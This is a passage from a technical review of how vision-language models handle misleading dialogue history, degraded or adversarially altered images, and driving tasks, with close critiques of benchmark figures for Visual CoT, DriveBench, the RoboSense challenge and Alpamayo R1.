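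The earlier MMHalSnowball results give another reason for doubt. When LLaVA-1.5 was asked to base its answer on the image, its accuracy after a false description fell from 15.0% to 13.4%. In MM-Snowball, accuracy rose from 0.5% to 33.1% with a similar request. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, but part of that rise probably comes from the new question.

Differences in question difficulty also affect the decline. All 11 models lose between 19 and 30 points at turn two, before the main false premise appears. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the dialogue history, but colours and positions are also harder to get right than the name of an animal. The questions at turns four and five contain the false premise, so a model could fail them even without any history. Separating these causes would require asking the models each question on its own, with only the image.

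Jiang and colleagues ran a different check, removing the first or second turn. The drop in accuracy then came one turn earlier, so it moves with the false premise rather than staying at a fixed turn. That fits snowballing, but the hard questions also came one turn earlier, so they could explain the shift too.

The effect of the history also depends on who wrote the earlier answers. The benchmark includes a correct and a false reply for every turn, but neither the paper nor its appendices specify whether a tested model sees these scripted replies or its own. If the history contains scripted false replies, turn four repeats the MMHalSnowball test with more steps. If it contains the model's own replies, it helps a model that rejected the premise at turn three and harms one that accepted it.

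In either case, the user introduces the error and the image stays clear, which is closer to a passenger's misleading remark in a driving prompt than to fog on the camera. MM-Snowball partly measures how readily a model contradicts a person, which would not matter if the model itself had misread the scene. The recovery also depends on the clear image, which a model rechecking a foggy frame would not have.

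### When the model wrote the history

Two other studies come closer to ordinary use. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) tests five open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, both with the running dialogue, including their own replies, and with each question in isolation. On one measure, hallucination was 11.7 percentage points higher with the dialogue. The models also covered less of the image, because they tended to repeat and extend their earlier claims instead of describing something new. The comparison shows the causal effect of the history as a whole, but it can't separate the effect of false statements from that of true ones or of the extra length.

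Sun, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When History Helps and Hurts*, kept the final task fixed and varied whether the earlier material was consistent with it. In one set of dialogues, the user asks a question about one clip and later asks it again about a new clip. The history includes the model's own replies. In five-turn dialogues, the median accuracy of 13 models, some of which handle only images or only sound, was 79.5% when both clips supported the same answer and 48.5% when they supported different answers.

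Part of that gap is probably another case of old text outweighing new evidence. A model can also score well in the first condition just by copying its old answer, which widens the gap. But when Sun and colleagues neutralised the old answer in the history, two of the three models they tested became less accurate. Repeating the question next to the new clip worked much better, raising Qwen3-Omni's accuracy from 81.8% to 95.2%. Qwen3-Omni could already recall the question 97% of the time when asked, so its main difficulty seems to have been applying an old question to new material, which a stale answer only partly explains.

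Visual or audio evidence could also displace other visual or audio evidence. In another set of dialogues, the final question was about an earlier clip while a newer one was on screen. Median accuracy was 78.9% when the newer clip competed only weakly with the earlier one and 19.9% when it suggested a plausible wrong answer. The harm is likely greater in these dialogues than in a random sample of conversations, because Sun and colleagues developed the benchmark to include measurable effects of conversation history.

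Neither of these confusions should be common in a driving system that sends the same frames with each fully worded question. The finding that models repeat earlier claims is more relevant, because the designer has asked the model to build on those claims.

### Does attention to the image fade?

The same competition occurs inside a single long answer, where the model's own reasoning supplies the text. In *Remember-R1* (2026), the share of attention that goes to the image falls as the reasoning proceeds on two benchmarks, even in a model trained specifically to keep using the image. In one example, the version without this training describes a blue sphere that isn't in a geometry picture, then includes it in a count and arrives at five spheres. *Visual Multi-Agent System* reports a similar decline over later turns when several VLMs pass written descriptions to one another.

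These measurements are correlations. A model that has already written down everything it needs from the image has little reason to return to it, so less attention need not mean worse answers. Attention is also a poor guide to influence. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, measured influence directly by blocking the model's access to one region of an image at a time. They recorded how much this lowered the probability of the words that the model had written:

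effect of region k = log P(word | full image, earlier words) − log P(word | image without region k, earlier words)

For one thinking model, Qwen3-VL-8B, ranking image regions by average attention gave a correlation of only 0.40 with their measured effects, hardly better than the 0.31 from random scores. The test didn't compare the image's influence with the text's, but it is a good reason not to treat attention plots as measurements of what a model relies on.

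Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, went beyond attention plots by interrupting three reasoning models at different points and making them answer immediately. Accuracy first rose with more reasoning, then levelled off or declined. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than 2% below its peak. Since the interruptions set the amount of reasoning, continued reasoning caused the decline. The effect was small, however, and the models still did better with full reasoning than with none.

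They then had GPT-5 classify the mistakes of one model, Vision-R1. About 55% were errors of perception, such as misreading a chart, and 33% were errors of logic. Some of the perception errors disappeared if the model stopped reasoning earlier. The paper gives their share as 32.35% in one place and calls it a majority in another. Both could be right if 32.35% is a share of all errors, which would be 59% of the perception errors. Either figure is generous, because a mistake counted as recoverable if the model was right at any one of several stopping points, even by a lucky guess.

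To test whether fading attention to the image was responsible, Tian, Zou and colleagues reinserted the image at four points in the reasoning. Attention to it jumped each time, and final accuracy rose by about 1.5%. They call "visual forgetting" the fundamental cause that holds back visual reasoning, and they developed a training method, VAPO, to counter it. Renewed access to the image does help, but the gain is too small for forgetting to be the main problem in a model whose errors are mostly perceptual. However, showing the same image again may be a weak remedy for forgetting.

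### Taking the image away

Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, did the opposite. They let eight models start reasoning normally, then deleted every image token from the context after 50, 100, 200 or 300 tokens of the answer. If models needed to keep consulting the image, this should have been disastrous. These are some of the accuracies on LogicVista, a test of visual logic, and HallusionBench, which uses illusions and misleading pictures:

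| | Image kept | Deleted after 50 | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.9% | 34.4% | 42.9% | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.6% | 27.9% | 35.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |
| HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% | 73.9% | 73.8% |

Deleting the image early seriously hurts performance on LogicVista, so the models were using it at that stage. Deleting it at 200 tokens causes only a small loss for most models. This is consistent with attention to the image, which peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined, but the deletion results provide causal evidence.

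Late deletions can't affect an answer that has already ended, so they are a weaker test than they appear. On HallusionBench, very few answers seem to have run past 200 tokens, so the unchanged scores in the last two columns mean little. Qwen3-VL-32B had many more long answers on LogicVista, and late deletion lowered its score there by four to six points.

Even so, the results count against the idea that declining attention to the image is harmful in itself. After the first few hundred tokens, the models could mostly work from the text they had written and what they had stored internally while the image was available. This is efficient if the text is right. But if the first few lines misdescribe the image, the model will need the image again to detect the error, and it may hardly be using the image by then. Sammani and Deligiannis did not test this case, because they measured average accuracy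 and did not look separately at answers that began with a misreading.

In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) also argue that long answers are unreliable because of the influence of context rather than length itself. This is consistent with the MMHalSnowball controls, in which a true description improved accuracy and a false one of similar length greatly reduced it.

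### Misreadings that later steps inherit

Studies of failed reasoning give some idea of how often it starts with a misreading. In *HopChain*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had annotators examine 20 wrong answers from each of 24 benchmarks, all from a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, and choose one main cause for each. Perception errors were the most common, followed by reasoning errors. Because the annotators chose only one main cause per answer, the results can't establish that an early error made later ones more likely.

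In one published example, a model was asked how many dots five ladybirds have in total. It counted one dot too many on three of them, then added the five numbers correctly and answered 22 instead of 19. The miscounts accumulated in the total, but none made another more likely. Wang and colleagues describe long reasoning as prone to errors that "compound", which can mean either this kind of accumulation or amplification, where one error makes others more likely.

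Work by Kang and colleagues suggests that models can also fail while still relying on the image. They tracked which image regions affected the model's words from one reasoning step to the next. In successful reasoning, the model settled on a stable set of regions, while in failures its reliance shifted about twice as far. The size of this shift gave some warning of failure when only 30% of the reasoning was complete. Given one failed and one successful case chosen at random, it ranks them correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is again a correlation, since a confusing image could cause both the larger shift and the wrong answer.

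On a test that asks whether a given object is in a picture, the model's reliance wandered when it made reasoning errors, but when it hallucinated, its reliance stayed concentrated on a single incorrect object from the early steps onwards. Kang and colleagues call this second pattern fixation. In those cases the model was still using the image, so the text had not displaced it, but the model was using the wrong part. Showing it the same picture again might only confirm the mistake.

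## Does reasoning in steps suffer more from degraded images than answering directly?

Some systems choose which part of an image to look at in a separate step, which researchers can switch off to see what changes. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with damaged images in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, the closest available study to a controlled test of whether reasoning in steps makes a model more fragile.

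In Visual CoT (visual chain-of-thought), the model first draws a box around the part of the image that seems most relevant to the question. Software crops that part, and the model answers from the crop and the whole image. Without this step, the same model answers from the whole image alone. Comparing the two avoids the main weakness of the RoboDriveVLM results, where the systems differed in much more than the number of steps. However, Visual CoT has only one intermediate result, which is a piece of the image rather than a written claim about it.

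Xu and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.5 and VisCoT, which was trained for this method. They used questions from four datasets: CUB (photographs of birds), SROIE (scanned receipts), DocVQA (documents) and TextCaps (photographs that contain text). They damaged the images in 12 ways. Eight were ordinary corruptions, such as noise, blur and reduced contrast, and four were adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes calculated to mislead the model's vision encoder. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the reference. Testing each model on each dataset with each kind of damage gave 96 comparisons.

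### The same model with and without a crop

Take LLaVA-1.5 on the bird questions, with Gaussian noise (random variation in every pixel):

- With the crop, accuracy falls from 76% to 66%, a relative loss of (76 − 66) / 76, or 13.2%.
- Without it, accuracy rises from 58% to 64%, a relative loss of (58 − 64) / 58, or −10.3%.

The stepwise version is still two points more accurate than the direct version on noisy images, even though the noise lowered its accuracy and raised the direct version's. Those opposite changes make the crop look harmful when the two versions are compared by relative loss.

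The full results follow the same pattern. Xu and colleagues report an average relative loss of 26.3% with the crop and 18.6% with direct answering, and the loss is larger with the crop in 70 of the 96 comparisons. Their detailed table gives 20.1% instead of 18.6% and 64 comparisons instead of 70, but the direction is the same. On damaged images, accuracy is higher with the crop in 79 of the 96 comparisons, equal in three and lower in 14.

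These are the accuracies averaged over both models and all 12 kinds of damage:

| | Direct, clean | Direct, damaged | With crop, clean | With crop, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 58.0% | 61.0% | 76.0% | 69.0% |
| SROIE | 9.5% | 6.0% | 33.9% | 21.6% |
| DocVQA | 14.3% | 10.4% | 23.8% | 17.6% |
| TextCaps | 54.0% | 43.7% | 64.8% | 44.9% |
| All four | 33.9% | 30.3% | 49.6% | 38.3% |

In RoboDriveBench, corrupted sensors increased the errors of the step-by-step and short-dialogue systems by about the same amount. Here the stepwise version loses more in absolute terms too, at 11.4 points versus 3.6, and its lead shrinks from nearly 16 points to eight. This is evidence that stepwise reasoning is more sensitive to degraded images.

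Much of the damage comes from adversarial attacks, which target the vision encoder, unlike ordinary corruptions such as fog. With only the eight ordinary corruptions, direct answering falls from 33.9% to 32.3%, and stepwise answering with the crop falls from 49.6% to 41.7%. The stepwise version still loses more, but it scores over nine points higher than direct answering.

On TextCaps, the stepwise version's lead almost disappears. Xu and colleagues write that when damage improves the direct version on CUB or TextCaps, it still scores below the stepwise version, but their table has exceptions. Zoom blur raises VisCoT's direct accuracy on TextCaps from 56% to 65%, while its stepwise accuracy falls from 68% to 58%. On the bird questions in CUB, both models score 58% stepwise and 64% directly when contrast is reduced. The stepwise advantage under damage is therefore common, but it depends on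 the task and the kind of damage.

### Why relative loss and accuracy disagree

A step that adds a lot of accuracy on clean images can also lose more accuracy when the images are degraded. Suppose noise wiped out everything the crop had added on the bird questions and did no other harm. The stepwise version would fall from 76% to 58%, a relative loss of 24%, but it would still be as accurate as the direct version, which would stay at 58%. Noise and blur would plausibly remove the crop's gains first, because a crop mainly helps with fine detail, which noise and blur destroy.

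Lucky changes can widen the gap further. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tracked individual answers on BENCH-C, a set of 849 multiple-choice questions with 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Across 13 models, corruption turned 23% of the correct answers wrong and 10% of the wrong answers right. If A is the accuracy on clean images, a the share of correct answers that become wrong, and b the share of wrong answers that become right, then

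accuracy under corruption = A × (1 − a) + (1 − A) × b

relative loss = a − b × (1 − A) / A

Suppose corruption makes 23% of correct answers wrong (a = 0.23) and 10% of wrong answers correct (b = 0.10), whichever system is used. A system that starts at 58% accuracy falls to about 49%, losing about 16% of its accuracy. One that starts at 76% falls to about 61%, losing about 20%. The more accurate system remains well ahead, but it loses a larger share because it has fewer wrong answers that corruption could correct by chance.

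The effect is probably smaller in the Visual CoT experiments, since a model is less likely to guess the total of a receipt than the right option out of four. The BENCH-C rates are not typical of ordinary use, because Sui and colleagues selected questions on which corruption had changed the answers of three small models. Still, their results show that ordinary differences between models can produce the same pattern. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on clean images of the 13 models, 66.7%, and the largest drop, 11.5 points. Falcon2-VLM started at 44.1% and lost only 4.0 points. Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly twice as large a share of its accuracy, but it was still right about 55% of the time on corrupted images, compared with about 40% for Falcon2-VLM.

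Sui and colleagues also scored how corruption changed the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options. As the corruption grew more severe, this score improved on questions the models had originally got wrong and worsened on those they had got right, but the improvement remained smaller than the decline. Sui and colleagues interpret the improvement as instability rather than recovery. Such instability might explain why direct answering seems to improve on noisy bird pictures, although with such a small test, chance is an equally good explanation.

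For safety decisions, accuracy under the expected conditions should usually come first. However, average accuracy over all questions is a crude guide, because missing a pedestrian matters more than misreading a licence plate.

Relative loss matters to someone who has tested a system only on clean images. In the bird example, they would expect 76% from the stepwise version and get 66%, while the direct version would do slightly better than expected. Relative loss also gives some warning about conditions worse than those tested. On CUB, Xu and colleagues found that as the damage became more severe, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell more steeply with the crop than without it, though it typically stayed higher with the crop at every level they tried. Across all four datasets, the damage removed about half of the stepwise version's lead. If the trend continued, roughly as much damage again would remove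 the rest.

### Does a badly chosen region cause the loss?

Xu and colleagues blame the crop for the fragility of Visual CoT. To check, they measured how well the model's box matched the correct one, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area shared by the two boxes / total area the two boxes cover

An IoU of 1 means the boxes match exactly, and 0 means they do not overlap. Types of damage that lowered the IoU more also tended to cause larger relative losses in final accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that errors in choosing the region carry over to the answer and make the whole process more fragile.

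Early errors probably do carry through to the answer, since a model that crops the wrong line of a receipt will often read out the wrong number. But the correlation between cropping errors and wrong answers does not establish this, much less that errors are amplified, because heavy blur makes the line harder both to find and to read. The model also still has the whole image at the last step, and may be able to answer from that even after a bad crop.

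Xu and colleagues tested more directly whether the crop matters by damaging it as well as the original image. With the eight ordinary corruptions, this lowered accuracy in all 64 comparisons, by about five points on average. Because they changed this intermediate result deliberately, the drop shows that the final answer depends on its quality. The adversarial attacks gave stranger results. Under one attack, VisCoT's accuracy on receipts rose from 6.0% to 16.5% when the crop was damaged too.

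Neither experiment distinguishes between choosing the wrong region and failing to read the right one. Giving the model the correct box on the damaged image would test this. If accuracy recovered, poor region choice would be the cause; otherwise, the selection step would have done little harm itself, and the cause would be lost detail in the image. Xu and colleagues instead added several more regions to the input, which might help but does not identify the cause.

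### How far to trust the figures

The test sets appear to be small. Every CUB score in the main accuracy table is an even number, which suggests about 50 questions, although some scores in the crop experiment, such as 60.5%, don't fit a 50-question test. With 50 questions, the fall from 76% to 66% is five questions, the rise from 58% to 64% is three, and the stepwise version's lead in noise is one. The standard error of a score near 60% would be about seven points. The overall pattern across the 96 comparisons is more reliable than any one of them, but they are not independent because they reuse the same questions.

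Low starting scores make the relative losses volatile. LLaVA-1.5 answers only 9% of the receipt questions correctly without the crop. A rise to 17% under elastic distortion, which warps the image, counts as a relative loss of −89%, and a fall to 2% as a loss of 78%. Both have the same weight in the average as results from datasets where the model gets most questions right.

Some cells in the table of losses are also wrong. For LLaVA-1.5 on receipts under zoom blur, it lists a relative loss of 90.9% with the crop, but the accuracy table shows a fall from 33% to 30%, which is a loss of 9.1%. It also lists losses for three of LLaVA-1.5's direct results on CUB under attack, although accuracy rose. Correcting these four cells gives average relative losses of 25.5% with the crop and 19.4% without it, so the conclusion doesn't change. VisCoT's scores under the four attacks on CUB are harder to correct,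 because the main table and the crop experiment give different values, such as 66% and 50%, for what seems to be the same condition.

Both models are small and predate the current generation, and their poor reading of documents limits what the results imply about newer models. The crop may also help because it gives the model a closer look at small print, which has little to do with reasoning and would explain why accuracy on receipts more than triples. A written description of a road doesn't give the model a closer look at the image. None of the 12 kinds of image damage is a weather effect, and none of the datasets concerns driving. A comparison of the driving model Alpamayo R1 with and without its written reasoning is more relevant to driving.

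### Driving answers without an image

A small loss under corruption can also mean that a model was hardly using the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with DriveBench, a benchmark of 20,498 questions and answers about driving scenes. They ran 12 VLMs on clean images, on images with each of 15 types of corruption, and with no image.

Corruption barely changed many of the scores. On perception questions, GPT-4o scored 35.4 with clean images and 35.3 with corrupted ones, while people's scores fell from 47.7 to 38.3. But GPT-4o scored 36.5 without any image, so its stable score doesn't show that it was more robust than a human driver.

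The multiple-choice results are easier to interpret because they do not depend on another model's grading. On questions about how a nearby object is moving, GPT-4o got 59.0% right with clean images and 59.5% with black ones, and LLaVA-1.5 (13B) scored 50.0% with both. LLaVA-NeXT, however, fell from 55.0% to 34.5%, and Qwen2-VL-72B from 60.0% to 23.5%. By relative loss, Qwen2-VL-72B is much more fragile than the 7B version, which lost only 2.5 points. Its answers also depended most on having a picture, which is desirable in a driving system.

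The text of the questions helps a model guess the answers. It identifies an object by its camera and its coordinates in the image, and a vehicle near the middle of the front camera's view is probably going straight ahead. LLaVA-1.5 consistently answered "Going Ahead" regardless of the image. That answer was correct for 78.6% of the questions about the car's own future movement in the driving dataset from which Xie and colleagues drew their questions. They rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but a model can still be biased toward common answers.

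DriveBench does not compare reasoning with direct answering, because its instructions ask every model to explain its answer, but it does complicate the comparison. An intermediate step that makes a model rely more on the image will probably increase its performance loss when the image is damaged, because the damage removes information the model was using. Plausible reasoning with little connection to the image could seem very stable in fog.

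Xie and colleagues also found that the models could often detect that an image was corrupted but rarely mentioned it unless asked. When the question named the corruption, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 8 points in snow and 9 in fog, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by 32 points in snow. Some replies stated that the object's movement was impossible to determine. The scoring counts this as a failure, though it may be a better basis for driving than a lucky guess. Writing down the weather before planning, as DriveVLM must, might also make a system more cautious, but DriveBench did not test this.

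Without such a prompt, a wrong intermediate answer may look as certain as a right one. When corruption turned a correct answer wrong in BENCH-C, the models assigned the wrong option an average probability of at least 68%. Sui and colleagues caution that these probabilities are not calibrated, so 68% does not mean the model would be right 68% of the time. But software that passed on any answer with a probability above one half would pass on many of these mistakes.

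### Challenge entries that seemed to lose nothing

The 2025 RoboSense Challenge included a two-phase competition with questions based on DriveBench. The organisers specified clean images for the first phase and corrupted images for the second. Two teams that prompted their models to reason in steps reported slightly higher scores in the second phase. This looks like evidence that stepwise reasoning can withstand corruption.

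Wu and Luo (2025), in *Enhancing Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving through Task-Specific Prompting and Spatial Reasoning*, report that Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 70.87% on clean data in the first phase and 72.85% on corrupted data in the second. But the two phases used different sets of questions, and Wu and Luo describe the datasets as distinct. According to RoboSense, the first phase had 1,396 questions and the second had 2,453, including 104 of a new type that asked which corruption was present. The scoring of open answers also changed. In the first phase, a language model alone judged them, while in the second, measures of word overlap with the reference answer made up 20% of the score.

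The system also changed between the phases. The prompts that Wu and Luo had developed on clean images scored 58.96% on the corrupted set, almost 12 points lower than on clean images. Further tuning on the corrupted data raised the score to 72.85%. Even the 12-point drop doesn't isolate the harm from corruption, because the questions and scoring also differ between the phases.

Yu, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts*, report scores of 66.85% and 67.37% with Qwen2.5-VL-32B. In the second phase, they asked the model for a scene description, an analysis and a plan, a sequence inspired by DriveVLM. They also gave it the dataset's annotations, which list the objects in the scene with their types, distances and movements, and told it that no other objects existed. The model therefore did not have to find these objects in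 the degraded images. The 96% accuracy they claim under severe corruption matches only their score on the multiple-choice perception questions.

The official results are less favourable. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The RoboSense Challenge*, give these weighted averages:

| Entry | Own report, clean | Own report, corrupted | Official, clean | Official, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Luo | 70.87% | 72.85% | 66.14% | 56.75% |
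| Yu and colleagues | 66.85% | 67.37% | 59.38% | 52.89% |
| Winning team, TQL | | | 63.41% | 60.40% |
| Baseline, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | | | 42.5% | 43.7% |

Both entries therefore did worse in the official scores. Nearly all of the second-phase disagreement over Wu and Luo's score comes from the prediction questions, on which they report 95.47% and Kong and colleagues list 51.45%. Neither publication explains the difference. Comparing the two phases reveals little about the effect of corruption, as the baseline's small rise shows. Without the new questions about the type of corruption, on which the baseline scored 81.7%, its second-phase average would be about 42%, roughly the same as in the first.

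The entries contain some evidence on reasoning, but neither Wu and Luo nor Yu and colleagues compared it with direct answering on the corrupted questions. On the clean questions, Wu and Luo's average rose by 7.83 points when they told the model to reason before answering instead of giving the answer first. On the corrupted questions, they asked it to consider several possible outcomes before choosing one, and the average rose from 62.38% to 71.64%. Almost all of that gain came from the prediction questions, where the official score is much lower, so it is weak evidence of a large benefit from extra reasoning on degraded input. Yu and colleagues also noticed that the language model used for grading gave higher scores to longer answers, which may bias the results in favour of reasoning.

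### Scoring each step in bad weather

None of these results shows where in a chain of driving answers the errors begin, but data from *AD2-Bench* (Wei, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) could. The benchmark contains about 10,000 real images of rain, snow, fog, sandstorms, night driving and complicated traffic, so it does not rely on software filters. For more than 5,000 of these images, experts wrote a full series of questions and answers that goes from perception, through the relations between objects and the risks they pose, to a driving suggestion. Unlike nuScenes, *AD2-Bench* has a reference answer for every intermediate step.

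Wei and colleagues use a language model to score each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy and completeness, then average over the N steps:

step accuracy = (1/N) × Σ score(A_i, reference answer i)

Each answer is scored separately for accuracy against a reference and for whether it follows logically from the previous answer. If a model misses a car and then reasons soundly about an empty road, its answers follow from one another but move further from the references. High logic scores alongside falling accuracy would therefore be a sign of error propagation. Averaging over the steps hides this pattern, because a chain that goes wrong at the start and recovers can get the same score as one that goes wrong at the end.

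The leading models that Wei and colleagues tested struggled to exceed 60% accuracy on the benchmark. That figure measures accuracy in difficult conditions but not how much the conditions reduced it, because there are no clear photographs of the same foggy moments for comparison. The benchmark also includes complex traffic, so bad weather can't be responsible for all of the errors. To find out whether the steps help or hurt, one would have to ask the same models for the final driving suggestion directly, and then again with the experts' correct answers to the earlier steps in place of their own.

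## Does an error in the reasoning change what the vehicle does?

A wrong scene description does no harm if the car brakes in time anyway. It becomes dangerous when the car's path depends on the description, or when the same fault has corrupted both. An engineer would need to know which is happening, because correcting the description should help if the path depends on it, but may achieve nothing if a foggy image caused both errors.

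Most of the evidence comes from NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which write a short explanation with each path instead of working through a series of questions. These experiments therefore test only the step from the written reasoning to the action, which is the last in a longer chain.

### Alpamayo R1 in noise, darkness and fog

Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran Alpamayo R1, which has 10 billion parameters, on 1,996 recorded driving scenarios. They used clean images and eight kinds of damage: four strengths of pixel noise, darkness, excessive brightness, and light and dense fog. Each kind of damage affected all the cameras at once. The model predicts 64 waypoints that cover the next 6.4 seconds. On clean images its average trajectory error is 2.00 metres, compared with 6.32 metres for simply assuming that the car continues straight ahead at its current speed. These are some of the results:

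| Damage | Average error | Explanations that changed | Paths deviating by more than 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest noise | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Darkness | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Dense fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Heaviest noise | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

The last column shows how far the path the model predicts from damaged images deviates from the one it predicts from clean images. Across all 15,968 runs on damaged images, the deviation averaged 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same and 21.8 metres when it changed. Kinds of damage that changed more explanations also produced larger deviations. The correlation was 0.99 across the eight kinds of damage, but 0.53 across individual runs.

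An explanation counts as changed if any word differs, but 98.9% of the changed explanations had a different action word or referred to a different object. In one case, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead" became "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention". This is the same error as in the fog example at the start, but from a real model.

Some of the worst damage also occurred in situations where it matters most. On clean images, Alpamayo R1 is most accurate when following another vehicle, with an error of 1.75 metres. The heaviest noise adds 0.34 metres to that error, a larger increase than in most other situations. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the model relies most on visual input when there is a clear vehicle to track.

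They describe the link between explanation and path as correlational, since noise could damage visual information that the model uses for both.

Their handling of randomness may also enlarge the gap. Alpamayo R1 uses random numbers to choose its words and to generate its path, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before each run so that the clean and damaged runs would match. If both steps draw on one sequence of random numbers, a change in the explanation's length would leave the path generator at a different point in that sequence, shifting the path regardless of the explanation's content. Running the same clean image with several seeds would show how much of the 21.8 metres arises this way.

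### How far apart are the paths?

Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe a deviation of more than 5 metres as "sufficient for multi-lane departure at highway speeds". That would be alarming, since 70.6% of the paths exceed it in the heaviest noise. However, their formula takes the norm of the difference between two whole paths. If the norm runs over all 64 waypoints, and d_i is the distance between the paths at waypoint i, then

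deviation = √(d_1² + d_2² + … + d_64²)

If two paths stay a constant distance d apart, their deviation is 8d. A deviation of 5 metres then means the paths are about 0.6 metres apart at each waypoint, less than a fifth of the width of a typical lane. If the gap instead grows steadily from zero, a deviation of 5 metres means the paths are about 1.1 metres apart after 6.4 seconds.

The published averages support this reading. The mean deviation over all the damaged runs is about 10.2 metres, which is too large to be an average per waypoint. The average distance between two predicted paths cannot exceed the sum of their average distances from the path actually driven, which is about 2.0 + 2.1 = 4.1 metres.

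On this reading, the paths were typically about half a metre apart at each waypoint when the explanation stayed the same and about 2.7 metres apart when it changed. The second distance is still large, but some of it may lie along the road, with the car further ahead or behind in the same lane. The changed path is also not necessarily worse, since even in the heaviest noise the average distance from the path actually driven rose by only 0.30 metres. The share of paths above 5 metres therefore shows how unstable the predictions are, but is a poor estimate of how many are dangerous.

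### The same model without its explanation

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also ran the model without its written explanation. The average error was lower with the explanation in all nine conditions, by 11.8% on average:

| Images | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.01 m | 2.31 m |
| Dense fog | 2.09 m | 2.34 m |
| Heaviest noise | 2.23 m | 2.53 m |
| Average of all eight kinds of damage | 2.06 m | 2.34 m |

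The error reportedly rises 15% more slowly with noise when the model writes an explanation, based on a line fitted to the four noise levels. But between clean images and the heaviest noise, the error rises by 0.22 metres with or without the explanation.

Averaged over all eight kinds of damage, the error rises by 2.6% with the explanation and 1.4% without it. As in most of the Visual CoT comparisons, the version that reasons has a slightly larger relative increase in error but remains clearly more accurate. Here, though, the difference between the two percentages amounts to two or three centimetres, which is too little to conclude that the version that reasons is more fragile.

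The size of the explanation's advantage is more informative. If wrong explanations were making the paths less accurate, the advantage should shrink as more explanations changed. Under the heaviest noise, more than half of the explanations changed, but the advantage was 0.30 metres, the same as on clean images. This is reasonable evidence against strong amplification in this model, at least on average.

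The comparison isn't a pure test of reasoning, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge, because they removed the explanation by limiting the model to one token of text. Alpamayo R1 learned to predict a path after writing a full sentence, so cutting the sentence off puts it in an unfamiliar state. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found that deleting R1's explanation moved the path 0.22 metres more than paraphrasing it did. Replacing the explanation with the same number of meaningless tokens moved the path only 0.03 metres more than paraphrasing. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from having any text at all in the expected place. But these figures measure how far the path moved, not whether it became less accurate.

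Another limit is that each test starts from a recorded scene, so the predicted path has no effect on the images that follow. In a real drive, a car that brakes late gets closer to the vehicle ahead, which changes the images it records next. The study can't show whether errors grow through this feedback.

### Explanation change as an alarm

Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the model wrote phrases such as "since the lane ahead is clear" with essentially the same confidence on clean and corrupted input, so the wording of an explanation did not indicate that the image was bad. They propose using the change in the explanation as an alarm instead.

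Across all kinds of damage, this alarm caught 65% of the deviations above 5 metres and went off in 10% of the other runs. It did best in the lightest noise, catching 78.7% with false alarms in 4.1%, and nearly as well in light fog. It was least dependable when the images were worst. It caught 60% in dense fog and 63% in the heaviest noise, where it also gave false alarms in 27% of the runs below the threshold. In the heaviest noise, the deviation averaged 8.6 metres even when the explanation stayed the same.

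Overall, 83% of the alarms were correct, but this figure depends on how common large deviations were, and they occurred in about 44% of the runs. If they had occurred in 1%, the same detection and false-alarm rates would have made only about 6% of the alarms correct. On the likely reading of the formula, 5 metres is also a small deviation, so many of the correct alarms would not concern a dangerous path.

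A more basic problem is that a car in fog has no clean version of the same image to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and do not claim to have built a working monitor. They suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next, or training a small model to predict large deviations from the explanation alone. Comparing successive explanations could catch a sudden fault, such as glare, but it would miss steady fog if the fog produced the same wrong explanation every time, as it might.

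*Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which small changes to the image altered Alpamayo R1's actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, without changing its explanation.

### Checking the path against the explanation

A monitor doesn't need a clean image if it checks whether the path matches the explanation. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this idea in *Drive the Thoughts*, using Alpamayo 1.5, a later model than R1, in a simulator that reconstructs real drives. They did not corrupt the images.

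Yu and colleagues first checked whether the explanations were right, judging 150 of them without looking at the predicted paths. An explanation counted as reliable if it matched the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense as an argument. One hundred passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 had a grounding failure, such as placing a vehicle directly ahead when it was in the next lane. Explanations about following a vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but those about changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. Because the scenes were chosen for variety, the one-third failure rate does not show how often the model is wrong in ordinary driving.

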